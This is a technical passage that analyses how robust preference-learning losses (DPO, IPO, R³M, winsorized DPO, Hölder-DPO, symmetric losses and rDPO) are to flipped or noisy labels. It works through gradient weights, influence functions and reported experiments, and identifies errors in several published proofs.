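If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, this is the right response. At a margin of 5, the model predicts that about one label in 149 will go the other way, and any reversals beyond that are good evidence that the margin is too large. A judge clicking the wrong button provides no such evidence, but the logistic loss doesn't account for such mistakes.

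A flipped obvious pair pulls at most twice as hard as a flipped tie, because the weight rises only from 0.5 to 1. Swapping the winner and loser also changes a pair's gradient by the same amount at every margin, as Yang and colleagues showed for log-linear models. For a tie, half of that change comes from removing the correct pull, while for an obvious pair nearly all of it comes from adding a pull in the wrong direction.

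The larger problem is that correct pairs pull only weakly once the model fits them. If 90 percent of pairs have a margin of 3 and 10 percent are flips with a margin of −3, the correct pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.04 to the average pull and the flips contribute 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.10. The margins therefore shrink until the two sides balance, even if each pair's weight has a ceiling. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, observed a similar concentration when they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on noisy preferences. As training went on, fewer than 30 percent of the pairs in a batch came to supply more than half of the gradient energy, the sum of the pairs' squared gradient lengths.

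### Bounded but never redescending

Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that DPO and conservative DPO have bounded influence, that IPO has unbounded influence, and that none of the three redescends. They also conclude that rDPO and Dr. DPO, two losses built for noisy labels, don't redescend, although their formula for Dr. DPO does give a fading weight.

Two of their other formulas contain slips. For conservative DPO, they subtract the reversed-label term, but the original definition adds it. With the printed sign, the limit is still 1 − c, but the weight would never drop below c, so training would push up the margins of well-fitted pairs forever. For IPO, they print a squared distance between σ(g/β) and 1/(2β). The logistic function flattens at strongly negative margins, so that version would redescend, contrary to their theorem. The gradient in their proof omits the stray σ and agrees with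 the original definition, so their conclusion about IPO still holds.

Their proof for DPO also has a gap. They infer from the upper bound described earlier that the limit isn't zero, which doesn't follow. The conclusion is still correct in a log-linear model, because the weight tends to 1 and ∇g does not shrink.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) treats preference losses as a family f(g), where f is convex and slopes downwards at g = 0. Because f is convex, its slope never decreases as g rises, so the weight −f′(g) never decreases as g falls. Since the weight is already positive at g = 0, no loss in the family can redescend. The family includes DPO, IPO, conservative DPO with c below one half, and the hinge loss of SLiC.

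The same paper shows that near g = 0 every smooth member of the family behaves like a squared loss, which is IPO up to scale. DPO and IPO therefore treat a flipped pair similarly early in training, when all margins are close to zero. The approximation gets worse as g moves away from zero. For DPO, the approximate weight is 1/2 − g/4, which gives 1.00 at g = −2, where the true weight is 0.88, and 1.75 at g = −5, where the true weight is 0.99.

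### R³M clips the weight

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, lower DPO's ceiling. Their method, R³M, adds to each pair's margin an adjustable slack δ, which stands for the annotator's bias on that pair, and charges a penalty for using it:

−log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|, with λ between 0 and 1.

A positive slack lets the model disagree with a label at a fixed price. Raising δ slightly lowers the first term at the rate 1 − σ(g + δ) and raises the penalty at the rate λ. If 1 − σ(g) is no greater than λ, slack costs more than it saves and the best δ is zero. Otherwise δ grows until 1 − σ(g + δ) = λ, which happens at

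δ = log(1/λ − 1) − g.

A negative slack would increase both terms, so it never occurs. The gradient weight is the DPO weight at the adjusted margin g + δ, and that weight equals λ whenever slack is in use. Minimising over the slack therefore gives

w(g) = min(1 − σ(g), λ).

With λ = 0.7, clipping begins at a margin of −0.85, and the weights at margins of 0, −2 and −5 are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. The loss follows the logistic curve above the threshold and a straight line below it, much like Huber's loss for ordinary measurements. It is still convex, so even a very implausible label keeps pulling at strength λ.

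Clipping doesn't reduce the influence of a reversed pair in the one-parameter example. It weakens the reversed pairs, but it also weakens the 10 percent of clean labels that favour B. The optimum moves from 2.20 to 2.47, where the curvature is lower, and the influence of a reversed pair becomes −10.8 instead of −10. A smaller λ doesn't help. If θ* is the new optimum, the influence is −10/σ(θ*), which is always slightly larger in magnitude than 10. R³M can protect only against bad labels that are less plausible than the ordinary disagreement among judges.

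Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true rewards if the number of corrupted pairs grows more slowly than the dataset, but this does not establish that slack helps. The theorem sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the fit over n pairs but sums the penalty, so the effective penalty per pair is 1. The weight 1 − σ(g) is always below 1, so every slack stays at zero and the estimator is the ordinary logistic fit. The error bound also contains a term proportional to the share of corrupted pairs, which does not vanish with more data if that share is fixed.

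The experiments are more encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on human preferences between summaries, without adding flips. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the resulting models' responses with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue, R³M won 64.1 percent of comparisons, DPO 59.9 percent and IPO 54.5 percent. On summaries, R³M won 62.1 percent, DPO 57.7 percent and IPO 55.1 percent. Each rate comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If we subtract losses from wins, R³M's lead over DPO is 3.9 points on dialogue and 2.3 on summaries. Some of that lead may come from larger margins in general, since clipping also moves the clean optimum outwards.

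R³M used slack on 1.2 percent of the dialogue pairs and 10.8 percent of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summary data may be noisier. But these shares aren't estimates of the noise rate, because they depend on λ and on how large the margins have grown. The 1.2 percent for dialogue is also far below the noise-rate estimates for HH.

The R³M robot simulations test flips of obvious comparisons. The logistic loss trains a separate reward model, and the corruption reverses the pairs with the largest gaps in true reward. With 12.5 percent of the pairs flipped, a simulated four-legged robot earned 75 percent of the return it gets from training on the true reward, and R³M raised this to 82 percent. With 25 percent flipped, it earned 21 percent without R³M and 26 percent with it. In another simulation, the return fell from 84 to 9 percent without R³M and from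 87 to 21 percent with it. The scores vary a good deal between runs, but on both tasks R³M's clipped loss failed at about the same level of corruption as the logistic loss.

### Winsorized DPO caps the loss

Winsorizing data means replacing extreme values with a less extreme cut-off. Liu and colleagues winsorize the losses in each training batch, after an initial stage that deals with labels that look reversed.

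That first stage computes each pair's loss with the label as recorded and with the label reversed. The difference is −g, so reversing the label reduces the loss most for pairs with strongly negative margins. The sparsemax function turns these differences into shares that add up to 1, most of them exactly zero. The method scales the shares up to a batch-wide budget and caps each at 1 to get a correction c_i for each pair. It then mixes the two losses in the proportions 1 − c_i and c_i. The weight becomes 1 − c_i − σ(g), which is the formula for conservative DPO with a separate smoothing level for each pair. A fully corrected pair has a weight of −σ(g), which is close to zero when its margin is strongly negative.

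The correction is very selective. Suppose a batch of 32 contains two pairs with negative margins, −8 and −5. Sparsemax gives the whole share to the pair at −8, because the gap between the two gains exceeds 1. That pair's correction reaches its limit of 1, the rest of the budget goes unused, and the pair at −5 keeps its DPO weight of 0.993. (Liu and colleagues give the budget as an average correction of 0.3 in one place and 0.15 in another. The outcome here is the same with either.)

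The second stage is meant for near-ties, where neither response is clearly better. It sets a threshold τ at the 70th percentile of the batch's losses and pulls higher losses towards it:

capped loss = (1 − κ_i) × loss + κ_i τ.

The cap weight κ_i lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the pair's share of the total excess over τ. If the update treats τ and κ_i as constants, capping multiplies the pair's gradient weight by 1 − κ_i. A fully capped loss is flat, so the pair has no pull, whereas R³M leaves a clipped pair with a pull of λ. A single extreme pair in a batch can therefore lose all its influence under winsorized DPO, as it would under a redescending loss. But the weight depends on the other pairs in the batch as well as on g, so the method does not minimise one fixed loss and the influence function derived earlier does not apply directly.

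The separation of reversed labels from near-ties is only approximate. A pair with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69, which is in the top 30 percent only after the model has learned to fit most other pairs better. The top 30 percent also includes reversed labels that the first stage missed, like the pair with a margin of −5.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs with safety labels. They randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the trained Pythia-2.8B's answer safer than the dataset's preferred response.

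| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| Winsorized DPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |

DPO, conservative DPO and IPO stayed within 1.5 points of one another at every noise level. IPO's unbounded weight did not visibly hurt its results, which fits the argument that its margins rarely become large. But label smoothing can lower scores substantially. On Llama-3-8B with no added flips, conservative DPO scored 59.5 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for DPO and 84.0 percent for winsorized DPO.

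Winsorized DPO is clearly the best of the four on Pythia-2.8B, but its win-rate lead over DPO shrinks from 15.7 points with no added flips to 13.3 points with 30 percent flipped. Liu and colleagues describe the gains as particularly pronounced under added flips, which is inconsistent with these win rates but slightly supported by a second measure. With added flips, the share of answers that an automatic safety judge called unsafe rose from 57.1 to 69.1 percent under DPO and from 13.0 to 22.1 percent under winsorized DPO, so the gap widened from 44 to 47 points. On both measures, most of the advantage was present without added flips. The method may be correcting noise already in the dataset, or reducing the pull of high-loss pairs may help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

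Capping high losses alone improved the results more than correcting apparent reversals alone. Liu and colleagues normally leave the correction off for the first 30 percent of training. When they applied it from the first step, performance was clearly worse and sometimes fell below plain DPO, because many correctly labelled pairs still had negative margins and the method swapped their labels.

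## What makes a preference loss redescending?

Winsorized DPO can cancel the pull of an extreme pair, but how much it cancels depends on the other pairs in the batch. A fixed loss can do the same only if its slope shrinks to zero at strongly negative margins. The DPO loss, −log σ(g), is almost equal to −g at those margins, so its slope stays close to −1. If a loss levels off at a ceiling instead, a pair with an extremely negative margin adds hardly more loss than one with a moderately negative margin, and the gradient weight fades along with the slope. A ceiling is sufficient but not necessary, because a loss that grows like log |g| never levels off, yet its slope still shrinks to zero. A loss whose slope shrinks this way can't be convex, so it may have more than one minimum.

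Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO loss has this shape. DPO minimises a measure of the distance between model and data, and they derived Hölder-DPO by changing that measure.

### From a logarithm to a power

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a data distribution p and a model q is the average of log p − log q over the data. Only log q depends on the model, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the average of −log q. Replacing q with σ(g) gives the DPO loss. This loss is sensitive to wrong labels because the slope of log q is 1/q. When the model gives a label a probability of one in a thousand, a small increase in q lowers the loss about a thousand times as much as the same increase would for a nearly certain label.

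In 1998 Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones proposed the density power divergence, which replaces the logarithm with a power. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013), in *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models*, write the corresponding loss for an observation x as

ℓ(x, q) = γ ∫ q(z)^(1+γ) dz − (1 + γ) q(x)^γ,

where γ is a positive constant. (This Fujisawa is a statistician, H. Fujisawa, and not the Masahiro Fujisawa of Hölder-DPO.) The second term lowers the loss when the model gives x a high probability. On its own it would make the model exaggerate the commonest outcomes, and with γ = 1 the best model would put all its probability on the single most common one. The first term corrects this by penalising concentrated distributions.

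The gradient of q^γ/γ is q^γ ∇log q. With γ = 1, an observation that the model gives a probability of 0.1 percent contributes a thousandth of the gradient it would under KL. As γ approaches zero, q^γ approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The density power divergence belongs to a larger family, which Kanamori and Fujisawa derive from the Hölder score

S(p, q) = φ(∫ p q^γ / ∫ q^(1+γ)) × ∫ q^(1+γ).

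Here φ is any function with φ(1) = −1 and φ(z) ≥ −z^(1+γ). The function φ(z) = γ − (1 + γ)z gives the density power loss. The lower limit, φ(z) = −z^(1+γ), gives the same estimates as the γ-divergence, which Fujisawa and Eguchi developed for heavily contaminated data. Both choices downweight improbable observations by the factor q^γ.

*Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) characterises the Hölder family by affine invariance, which means that a change of units, say from metres to feet, leaves the fitted model essentially the same. This property has little to do with preference data, because preference labels have no units. The reason to use the family here is the factor q^γ, and other losses could supply a similar factor.

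### The theorem

Fujisawa and colleagues put σ(g) in the place of q. Their theorem gives the influence of flipped pairs on the optimum, leaving out any part that does not depend on those pairs. The rest is proportional to the size of

E_flip[σ(g)^γ ∇ℓ_DPO],

where E_flip averages over the flipped pairs and ∇ℓ_DPO is the gradient of the DPO loss. Each flipped pair acts as it would under DPO, multiplied by a power of the probability that the clean model gives to its label.

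The Hölder-DPO paper calls a loss redescending if the influence of flipped pairs goes to zero as the implicit reward of the response labelled as the loser, β log(π_θ/π_ref), goes to infinity. If the other response's reward stays fixed, the margin g then goes to minus infinity. A corollary states that Hölder-DPO meets this definition as long as the policy gradient is bounded and does not change too abruptly with θ. This is because σ(g)^γ goes to zero while the DPO gradient stays bounded, so their product goes to zero.

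The redescending property is weaker than the one Fujisawa and colleagues describe in their abstract, which is that a redescending objective yields identical parameters even under severe label noise. The definition covers only the rate of change at ε = 0, in the limit of infinitely implausible labels, so it guarantees nothing for a wrong label that is merely unlikely under the clean model.

For heavy contamination, they add an assumption called tail contamination, which says that the average of σ(g)^γ over the flipped pairs is close to zero near the clean optimum. Flips of obvious comparisons satisfy this, but flips of close comparisons do not, because a flipped tie has σ(g) = 0.5, so σ(g)^γ is still 0.25 when γ = 2. If human errors fall mostly on hard cases, as Pan and colleagues argue, much of the real noise violates the assumption.

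### The loss in the code

The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues train with is

ℓ(g) = −(1 + γ)σ^γ + γσ^(1+γ),

with σ short for σ(g). Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *HolderDPO*, their public code, replace the DPO loss with this one and change nothing else. The loss falls from 0 at very negative margins to −1 at very positive ones. The derivative of σ with respect to g is σ(1 − σ), so the gradient weight is

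w(g) = γ(1 + γ)σ^γ(1 − σ) − γ(1 + γ)σ^(1+γ)(1 − σ) = γ(1 + γ)σ^γ(1 − σ)².

The factor σ^γ shrinks the weight toward zero for implausible labels. The factor (1 − σ)² does the same for labels the model already fits, and shrinks the weight faster than DPO's single factor of 1 − σ.

| Loss | Weight at g = 2 | at g = 0 | at g = −2 | at g = −5 | Margin with the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
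| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | none |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.013 | −0.69 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.066 | 0.375 | 0.066 | 0.00027 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 4 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.0031 | 0.00000004 | 0.69 |

The weight peaks where its derivative is zero, at σ = γ/(γ + 2), or a margin of log(γ/2). With γ = 4, the peak is at σ = 2/3, so a pair gets the most weight when the model already favours the recorded winner. Because the loss always falls by 1 in total, the area under the weight curve is 1 for every γ. Changing γ therefore shifts weight from one range of margins to another without changing the total.

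Fujisawa and colleagues use γ = 2 by default, which puts the peak at g = 0, where every pair starts training. A flipped pair and a correct one therefore start with the same weight, as they do under DPO. The loss can weight them differently only after training on other pairs has changed their margins.

At the default setting of γ = 2, the weight is 6σ²(1 − σ)², which has the same value at margins g and −g. The Hölder-DPO paper doesn't mention this symmetry. In the earlier dataset, 90 percent of pairs have a margin of 3 and 10 percent are flips with a margin of −3, and the flips outweigh the correct pairs under DPO. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, every pair has a weight of 0.012, so the correct pairs outweigh the flips by nine to one.

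They would win at any other margin too, and this means that the margins never stop growing. Suppose judges favour one response of a single pair with probability p. For γ below 2, the optimal margin is

g* = log[p/(1 − p)] / (2 − γ),

so only γ = 1 gives the log-odds that DPO gives. As γ approaches 2 the optimum moves off to infinity, and at γ = 2 there is no finite optimum unless the labels are split exactly evenly. A pair with 60 percent agreement and a pair with 99 percent agreement are then both on their way to certainty, though the first travels more slowly. DPO has this problem only when the labels are unanimous. With γ above 2, the margin can even run off in the wrong direction if it starts far enough below zero.

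In the simplest example, the loss has no optimum at the value of γ that Fujisawa and colleagues use in their main experiments, so it has no influence function. In practice, training stops after a few passes through the data, while the margins are still finite, and the gradient weights still describe how each pair affects the model during training. But to compute an influence, we need a smaller γ.

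### The one-parameter example again

With γ = 1, the weight is 2σ(1 − σ)² and the loss is (1 − σ)² − 1, the squared error of the model's probability minus 1. In the running example, where 90 percent of clean labels favour response A, the optimum is θ* = 2.197, the same as under DPO.

A reversed pair with a feature difference of 1 has a margin of −2.197, so the model gives its label a probability of 0.1. The gradient is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.162, less than a fifth of the 0.9 under DPO. The average gradient of the clean pairs is 2σ(1 − σ)(σ − 0.9), and its slope at the optimum is 2 × 0.09² = 0.0162. The influence is therefore −0.162/0.0162 = −10, the same as under DPO.

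If the reversed pair instead has a feature difference of 3, its margin is −6.59, the model gives its label a probability of 1 in 730, and the weight drops to 0.0027. Multiplying the weight by the leverage of 3 and dividing by the curvature gives an influence of −0.51, compared with −33.3 under DPO. The table covers other feature differences.

| Feature difference of the reversed pair | Clean model's probability for its label | Influence under DPO | Influence under Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 |
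|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | −4.2 | −8.7 |
| 1 | 10% | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | 1.2% | −22 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 0.14% | −33 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.002% | −56 | −0.01 |

For strongly contradicted labels the protection is very good. Under DPO, leverage keeps raising the influence as the feature difference grows. Under Hölder-DPO the weight shrinks exponentially while leverage grows only in proportion, so the influence goes to zero even without the bound on policy gradients. (With that bound, a log-linear model with fixed parameters can't reach an infinitely negative margin in the first place. The influence becomes small and stops there.)

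The ordinary reversed pair keeps its full influence because its label looks the same as some clean ones. Among pairs with a feature difference of 1, a tenth of the clean labels also favour B. If a loss has an optimum that matches the share of labels, that optimum moves when the share changes. With a contamination share ε, the optimum satisfies σ(θ) = 0.9(1 − ε) under both losses, so the exact shift is also the same under both, at 1 percent corruption and at 20 percent. Choosing another γ below 2 doesn't help, because it multiplies the optimum and the shift by the same number.

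A redescending loss protects against a wrong label only if other pairs contradict it. The reversed pair with a feature difference of 3 is harmless because thousands of ordinary pairs have fixed θ near 2.2, where the model assigns that pair's label a probability close to zero. If a dataset contains a flipped pair on a subject that no other pair covers, its margin starts at zero, as every pair's does, its weight is near the maximum, and no other pair counteracts it. The model then learns the wrong preference under Hölder-DPO, just as it does under DPO.

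However, a redescending loss can do worse than an ordinary one when the labeling errors are on fairly close comparisons. In the first row of the table, a reversed pair with a feature difference of 0.5 has about twice the influence under Hölder-DPO that it has under DPO. Hölder-DPO reduces the weight of well-fitted clean pairs as well as bad ones, so the curvature is 0.0162 instead of 0.09, and a mildly implausible label shifts the optimum more. The effect gets stronger as the clean labels become more consistent. At 99 percent agreement, both losses have their clean optimum at 4.60. If reversed pairs with a difference of 0.5 then replace 1 percent of the data, the optimum falls to 4.22 under DPO and to 3.51 under Hölder-DPO.

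### A gap in the proof

The theorem leaves out any part of the influence that doesn't depend on the flipped pairs. If that part isn't zero, the influence approaches it as the flips become more implausible, so the loss doesn't redescend. Fujisawa and colleagues rely on an incorrect lemma to rule this out.

At the clean optimum the gradient of the Hölder score is zero. This gradient is a sum of two terms, one averaged over the data and the other integrated over all possible examples. The lemma infers that each term must be zero separately, but two terms can also cancel. For the density power divergence the condition amounts to

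E_p[q^γ ∇log q] = ∫ q^(1+γ) ∇log q.

If the model is correct, as the theory assumes, then p equals q, so the two sides are the same integral and are equal whatever its value.

Contamination changes the average on the left and leaves the integral on the right alone. The influence is therefore proportional to

E_flip[q^γ ∇log q] − ∫ q^(1+γ) ∇log q.

The first term fades as the corrupted examples become more implausible, while the second stays constant. This constant is a familiar part of the density power influence function in classical statistics, and it can affect the fit. Suppose measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and extremely large values replace 20 percent of them. Fitting a normal distribution by density power with γ = 1 gives a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 1.18. The mean is unaffected because its constant is zero by symmetry.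 The standard deviation rises because the outliers, though they exert no pull themselves, take a fifth of the weight from the data term. The integral keeps its full weight, and a wider curve makes it smaller.

Kanamori and Fujisawa make the same point for large contamination shares. The density power loss behaves as if the clean distribution had shrunk to (1 − ε)p, so its minimiser differs from the true parameters even when the outliers don't overlap with the model. The γ-divergence avoids this problem because the factor 1 − ε multiplies the whole score, which doesn't change the minimiser. They fix the density power loss by fitting c × q instead of q, where c is a free scale that can take the value 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues use this scale in their theory and prefer density power to the γ-divergence because c also gives an estimate of the noise rate. However, the scale is missing from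 both the final formula for their training loss and their code.

The loss they actually train with doesn't need it. The integral over all possible examples was intractable, so they replaced it with an average over the training sample, the same sample that supplies the other term. Now a flipped pair enters both terms or neither. If the flipped pairs have σ(g) close to zero near the clean optimum, they add almost nothing to the loss there, and the average over the mixture is

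(1 − ε) × average clean loss.

This objective has the same local minimum for every ε. The usual influence formula also applies, because the objective is again an average of separate losses for separate pairs, with no constant left over. So the implemented loss does redescend, though the published proof doesn't show it. Fujisawa and colleagues list the substitution among their limitations as a coarse approximation, but it gives the loss the redescending property they wanted. This doesn't establish whether training finds the right minimum.

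### A label's probability is not a density

The integral is awkward because the theory uses σ(g) as the wrong kind of probability. σ(g) is the probability of a label for a given pair, so it sums to 1 over that pair's two possible labels. The theory treats it as a density over whole examples (prompt, responses and label together), and the tail assumption even equates it with the distribution that generated the dataset. But a density must total 1, and σ(g) summed over all possible examples equals the number of possible pairs, which is enormous.

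Under DPO, confusing the probability of a label with the probability of a whole example does no harm. The probability of a whole example is the probability of drawing the pair times the probability of its label given the pair. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the term for drawing the pair drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on θ. A density power loss for whole examples would instead raise the product to a power, which would weight each pair by a power of the probability of drawing it. That probability is unknown, and there's no obvious reason to want the weighting.

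The difficulty disappears if we apply the divergence to the label alone and then average over pairs. With only two possible labels, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (2016) writes the density power divergence in this form, as a sum over every outcome. For a preference pair, the loss becomes

γ[σ^(1+γ) + (1 − σ)^(1+γ)] − (1 + γ)σ^γ,

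with the gradient weight

γ(1 + γ)[σ^γ(1 − σ)² + σ(1 − σ)^(1+γ)].

Both parts of the weight go to zero as σ does, so this version also redescends, and it requires no approximation. Its optimum for a single pair is the log-odds of the labels at every γ. When divided by γ, it approaches the DPO loss as γ goes to zero. The implemented loss does not, because its weight, rescaled in the same way, approaches (1 − σ)², which gives a single pair half the margin it has under DPO.

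At γ = 1 the two-label weight is exactly twice the implemented weight, so the two losses have the same optima and influence functions, and the worked example holds for both. At the default γ = 2 the losses differ substantially. The two-label weights at margins of 0, −2 and −5 are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.040, so a pair at −5 has about 5 percent of the weight it had at zero. Under the implemented loss it has less than 0.1 percent. The implemented loss reduces the weight faster, but its margins no longer reflect how strongly the judges agree.

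## Which other losses resist random flips, and by what route?

Hölder-DPO reduces the influence of a wrong label only if the rest of the data contradicts it, but this works even for a single wrong label. A loss can also reach the right optimum without reducing that influence, provided that the effects of the wrong labels cancel out on average. This requires the flips to be random, but it works whether or not the rest of the data contradicts them.

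### Symmetric losses

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant. A preference pair has two possible labels, with margins g and −g, so the condition is

ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = C.

The sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(g), is a simple example with C = 1.

Suppose that each label flips with probability ε, whatever the pair, and let L(θ) be the average loss on clean data. A flip turns g into −g, and symmetry gives ℓ(−g) = C − ℓ(g). The expected loss on the noisy data is therefore

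(1 − ε)L(θ) + ε[C − L(θ)] = (1 − 2ε)L(θ) + εC.

For any flip rate ε below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the parameters that minimise the clean loss also minimise the noisy one. The result is exact and holds even at 49 percent flips.

The average gradient also shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε at every θ, so random flips slow gradient descent on the full data without changing its path. At the clean optimum, the average gradient of the flipped examples is zero, so they have no influence as a group, although any one of them still moves the parameters.

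Hölder-DPO belongs to this family at its default setting, γ = 2. Its loss is then −3σ² + 2σ³, which is symmetric because adding the same expression with 1 − σ in place of σ gives exactly −1. No other γ makes the loss symmetric. Symmetry explains why the method still works when Fujisawa and colleagues flip 40 percent of labels at random, whereas a derivative taken at ε = 0 cannot explain this. At that flip rate, the average gradient points in the same direction as it would without flips and is a fifth as long.

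Exact symmetry doesn't seem to be necessary for resisting random flips. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the sentiment model's average reward was 0.90 at γ = 1, 0.94 at γ = 2, and between 0.94 and 0.96 at γ from 4 to 8. The reward is lowest at γ = 1, where margins stop at the log-odds of the noisy labels instead of growing without limit.

A symmetric loss need not redescend. The unhinged loss, −g, has a weight of 1 at every margin, so even an absurd label gets full weight, but the effects of random flips still cancel. It is essentially the only convex symmetric loss. Symmetry means that ℓ(g) = C − ℓ(−g), and if ℓ is convex, the right side is concave, so ℓ is both and must be a straight line. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that three non-convex losses (sigmoid, ramp and probit) tolerate random flips, and cites earlier counterexamples showing that the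 hinge, logistic and exponential losses can fail to.

### What symmetry costs

If a share p of the labels on a single pair favours response A, the average of a symmetric loss is (2p − 1)ℓ(g) plus a constant, where g is the margin in favour of A. When ℓ falls steadily as g rises, as the sigmoid loss does, the best margin is plus infinity for any p above one half. *ROPO* proves the same result for the sigmoid loss, showing that the optimal model gives the majority response a probability of 1, with or without flips. Random flips leave this optimum unchanged partly because it doesn't depend on the size of the majority.

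DPO has the opposite problem. Its logistic loss is strictly proper, which means that its only optimum is the true probability of each label. According to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), such a loss recovers the noisy probability when labels are noisy. In the earlier example, 20 percent flips lower 90 percent agreement to 74 percent, and DPO fits the 74 percent. A clean pair with 74 percent agreement would produce the same labels, so a loss that isn't given the flip rate can't both recover the true probabilities and tolerate flips.

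The tolerance matters more when pairs share parameters than it does on a single pair, where 74 percent still favours the right response. One example is a log-linear model with two features and clean labels that are always right. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (20, 0) in a quarter of the pairs, (1, −1) in half of them, and (1, 5) in the other quarter. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio devised this arrangement to show that random label noise defeats a class of boosting algorithms. Any positive parameters with θ₁ larger than θ₂ rank every pair correctly.

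With 20 percent random flips, the DPO optimum is θ = (0.082, 0.130). The three groups have margins of 1.64, −0.05 and 0.73, so the model narrowly misranks the second group, which contains half of all the pairs. This happens because the first group's feature difference is so large that flips hold θ₁ close to 0.08, and the third group then pushes θ₂ above θ₁. Under the sigmoid loss, flips do not change the order of parameter settings from best to worst, so a setting that ranks all three groups correctly by wide margins remains the best.

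The proof averages over all the ways the labels could have been flipped. With only one label per pair, a model flexible enough to memorise every label can minimise a symmetric loss by fitting the flipped labels too. Symmetry helps only to the extent that shared parameters or a short training run prevent the model from fitting them.

### When some pairs flip more often than others

If pair x flips at its own rate ε_x, the same algebra applies to each pair separately. The average noisy loss becomes

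average of (1 − 2ε_x) × clean loss on x, plus a constant.

The noise now gives each pair its own weight. A pair that judges mislabel 45 percent of the time has a weight of 0.1, and one that they mislabel 5 percent of the time has a weight of 0.9. This weighting may be tolerable if the hard pairs are the noisy ones. But if judges mislabel some pairs 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier case where all the errors fall on a quarter of the data, those pairs have a weight of −0.6, and minimizing the loss trains the model to get them wrong.

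Ghosh and colleagues prove that uneven flip rates below one half leave the optimum unchanged if the clean loss can reach zero. Preference data rarely meets this condition. If judges agree 90 percent of the time on every pair, for example, the minimum sigmoid loss is 0.1. For such cases, Ghosh and colleagues show that the clean loss of the noisy optimum is at most the clean minimum divided by 1 − 2ε_max, where ε_max is the highest flip rate. With a minimum of 0.1 and a highest flip rate of 40 percent, the bound is 0.5, the same loss as a model that guesses at random on every pair.

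In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to extend the guarantee to judges who err more in one direction. Their method, SymPO, applies a symmetric loss to the DPO margin. They argue that randomly swapping the two responses turns unequal error rates into a single average rate. This is correct for a judge who favours whichever response comes first, if the original order was random.

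The guarantee for symmetric losses does not cover the motivating case of a judge who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Suppose this judge is always right when GPT-4 deserves to win and wrong 40 percent of the time when it doesn't. The pairs GPT-4 should win then have a weight of 1, and the others have a weight of 0.2. Swapping the positions of the responses doesn't change these weights, so a symmetric loss can still teach the model to prefer whatever marks a response as GPT-4's.

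Nishimori and colleagues also prove that a reward model can be good enough even if it learns only which response is better, and not by how much. If the learned reward r puts all responses in the true order, the language model that best balances r against the penalty for drifting from the reference model gets a higher true reward than the reference model does. That language model multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so the change in average true reward is proportional to the covariance of true reward and exp(r/β), which is positive because the two rise together. The theorem guarantees only some improvement, however small, and it also covers the logistic loss on clean data, so the case for symmetric losses still rests on random flips.

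### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues cancel the flips without giving up the probabilities, at the price of having to know the flip rate. Their loss, rDPO, takes an assumed rate c and combines the DPO loss ℓ for the recorded label with the loss for the reversed one:

[(1 − c)ℓ(g) − cℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2c).

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the clean DPO loss. Let m be the margin under the correct label, so that the recorded margin is m with probability 1 − c and −m with probability c. In the numerator of the average, the terms −c(1 − c)ℓ(−m) and +c(1 − c)ℓ(−m) cancel. This leaves [(1 − c)² − c²]ℓ(m)/(1 − 2c), which simplifies to ℓ(m) because (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c.

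Because ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g for the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

ℓ(g) − [c/(1 − 2c)] g,

which is DPO plus a multiple of the unhinged loss. The gradient weight is 1 − σ(g) + c/(1 − 2c). For an implausible label it tends to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c), or 1.33 when c is 0.2, compared with 1 under DPO. Each flipped pair therefore pulls harder than before, but the correct pairs also gain the same constant, and they are in the majority. Conservative DPO makes the opposite adjustment. Its loss simplifies to ℓ(g) + cg, which shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. *ROPO* points out that conservative DPO also tolerates random flips when c is exactly one half, but it then ignores the labels and pulls every margin to zero.

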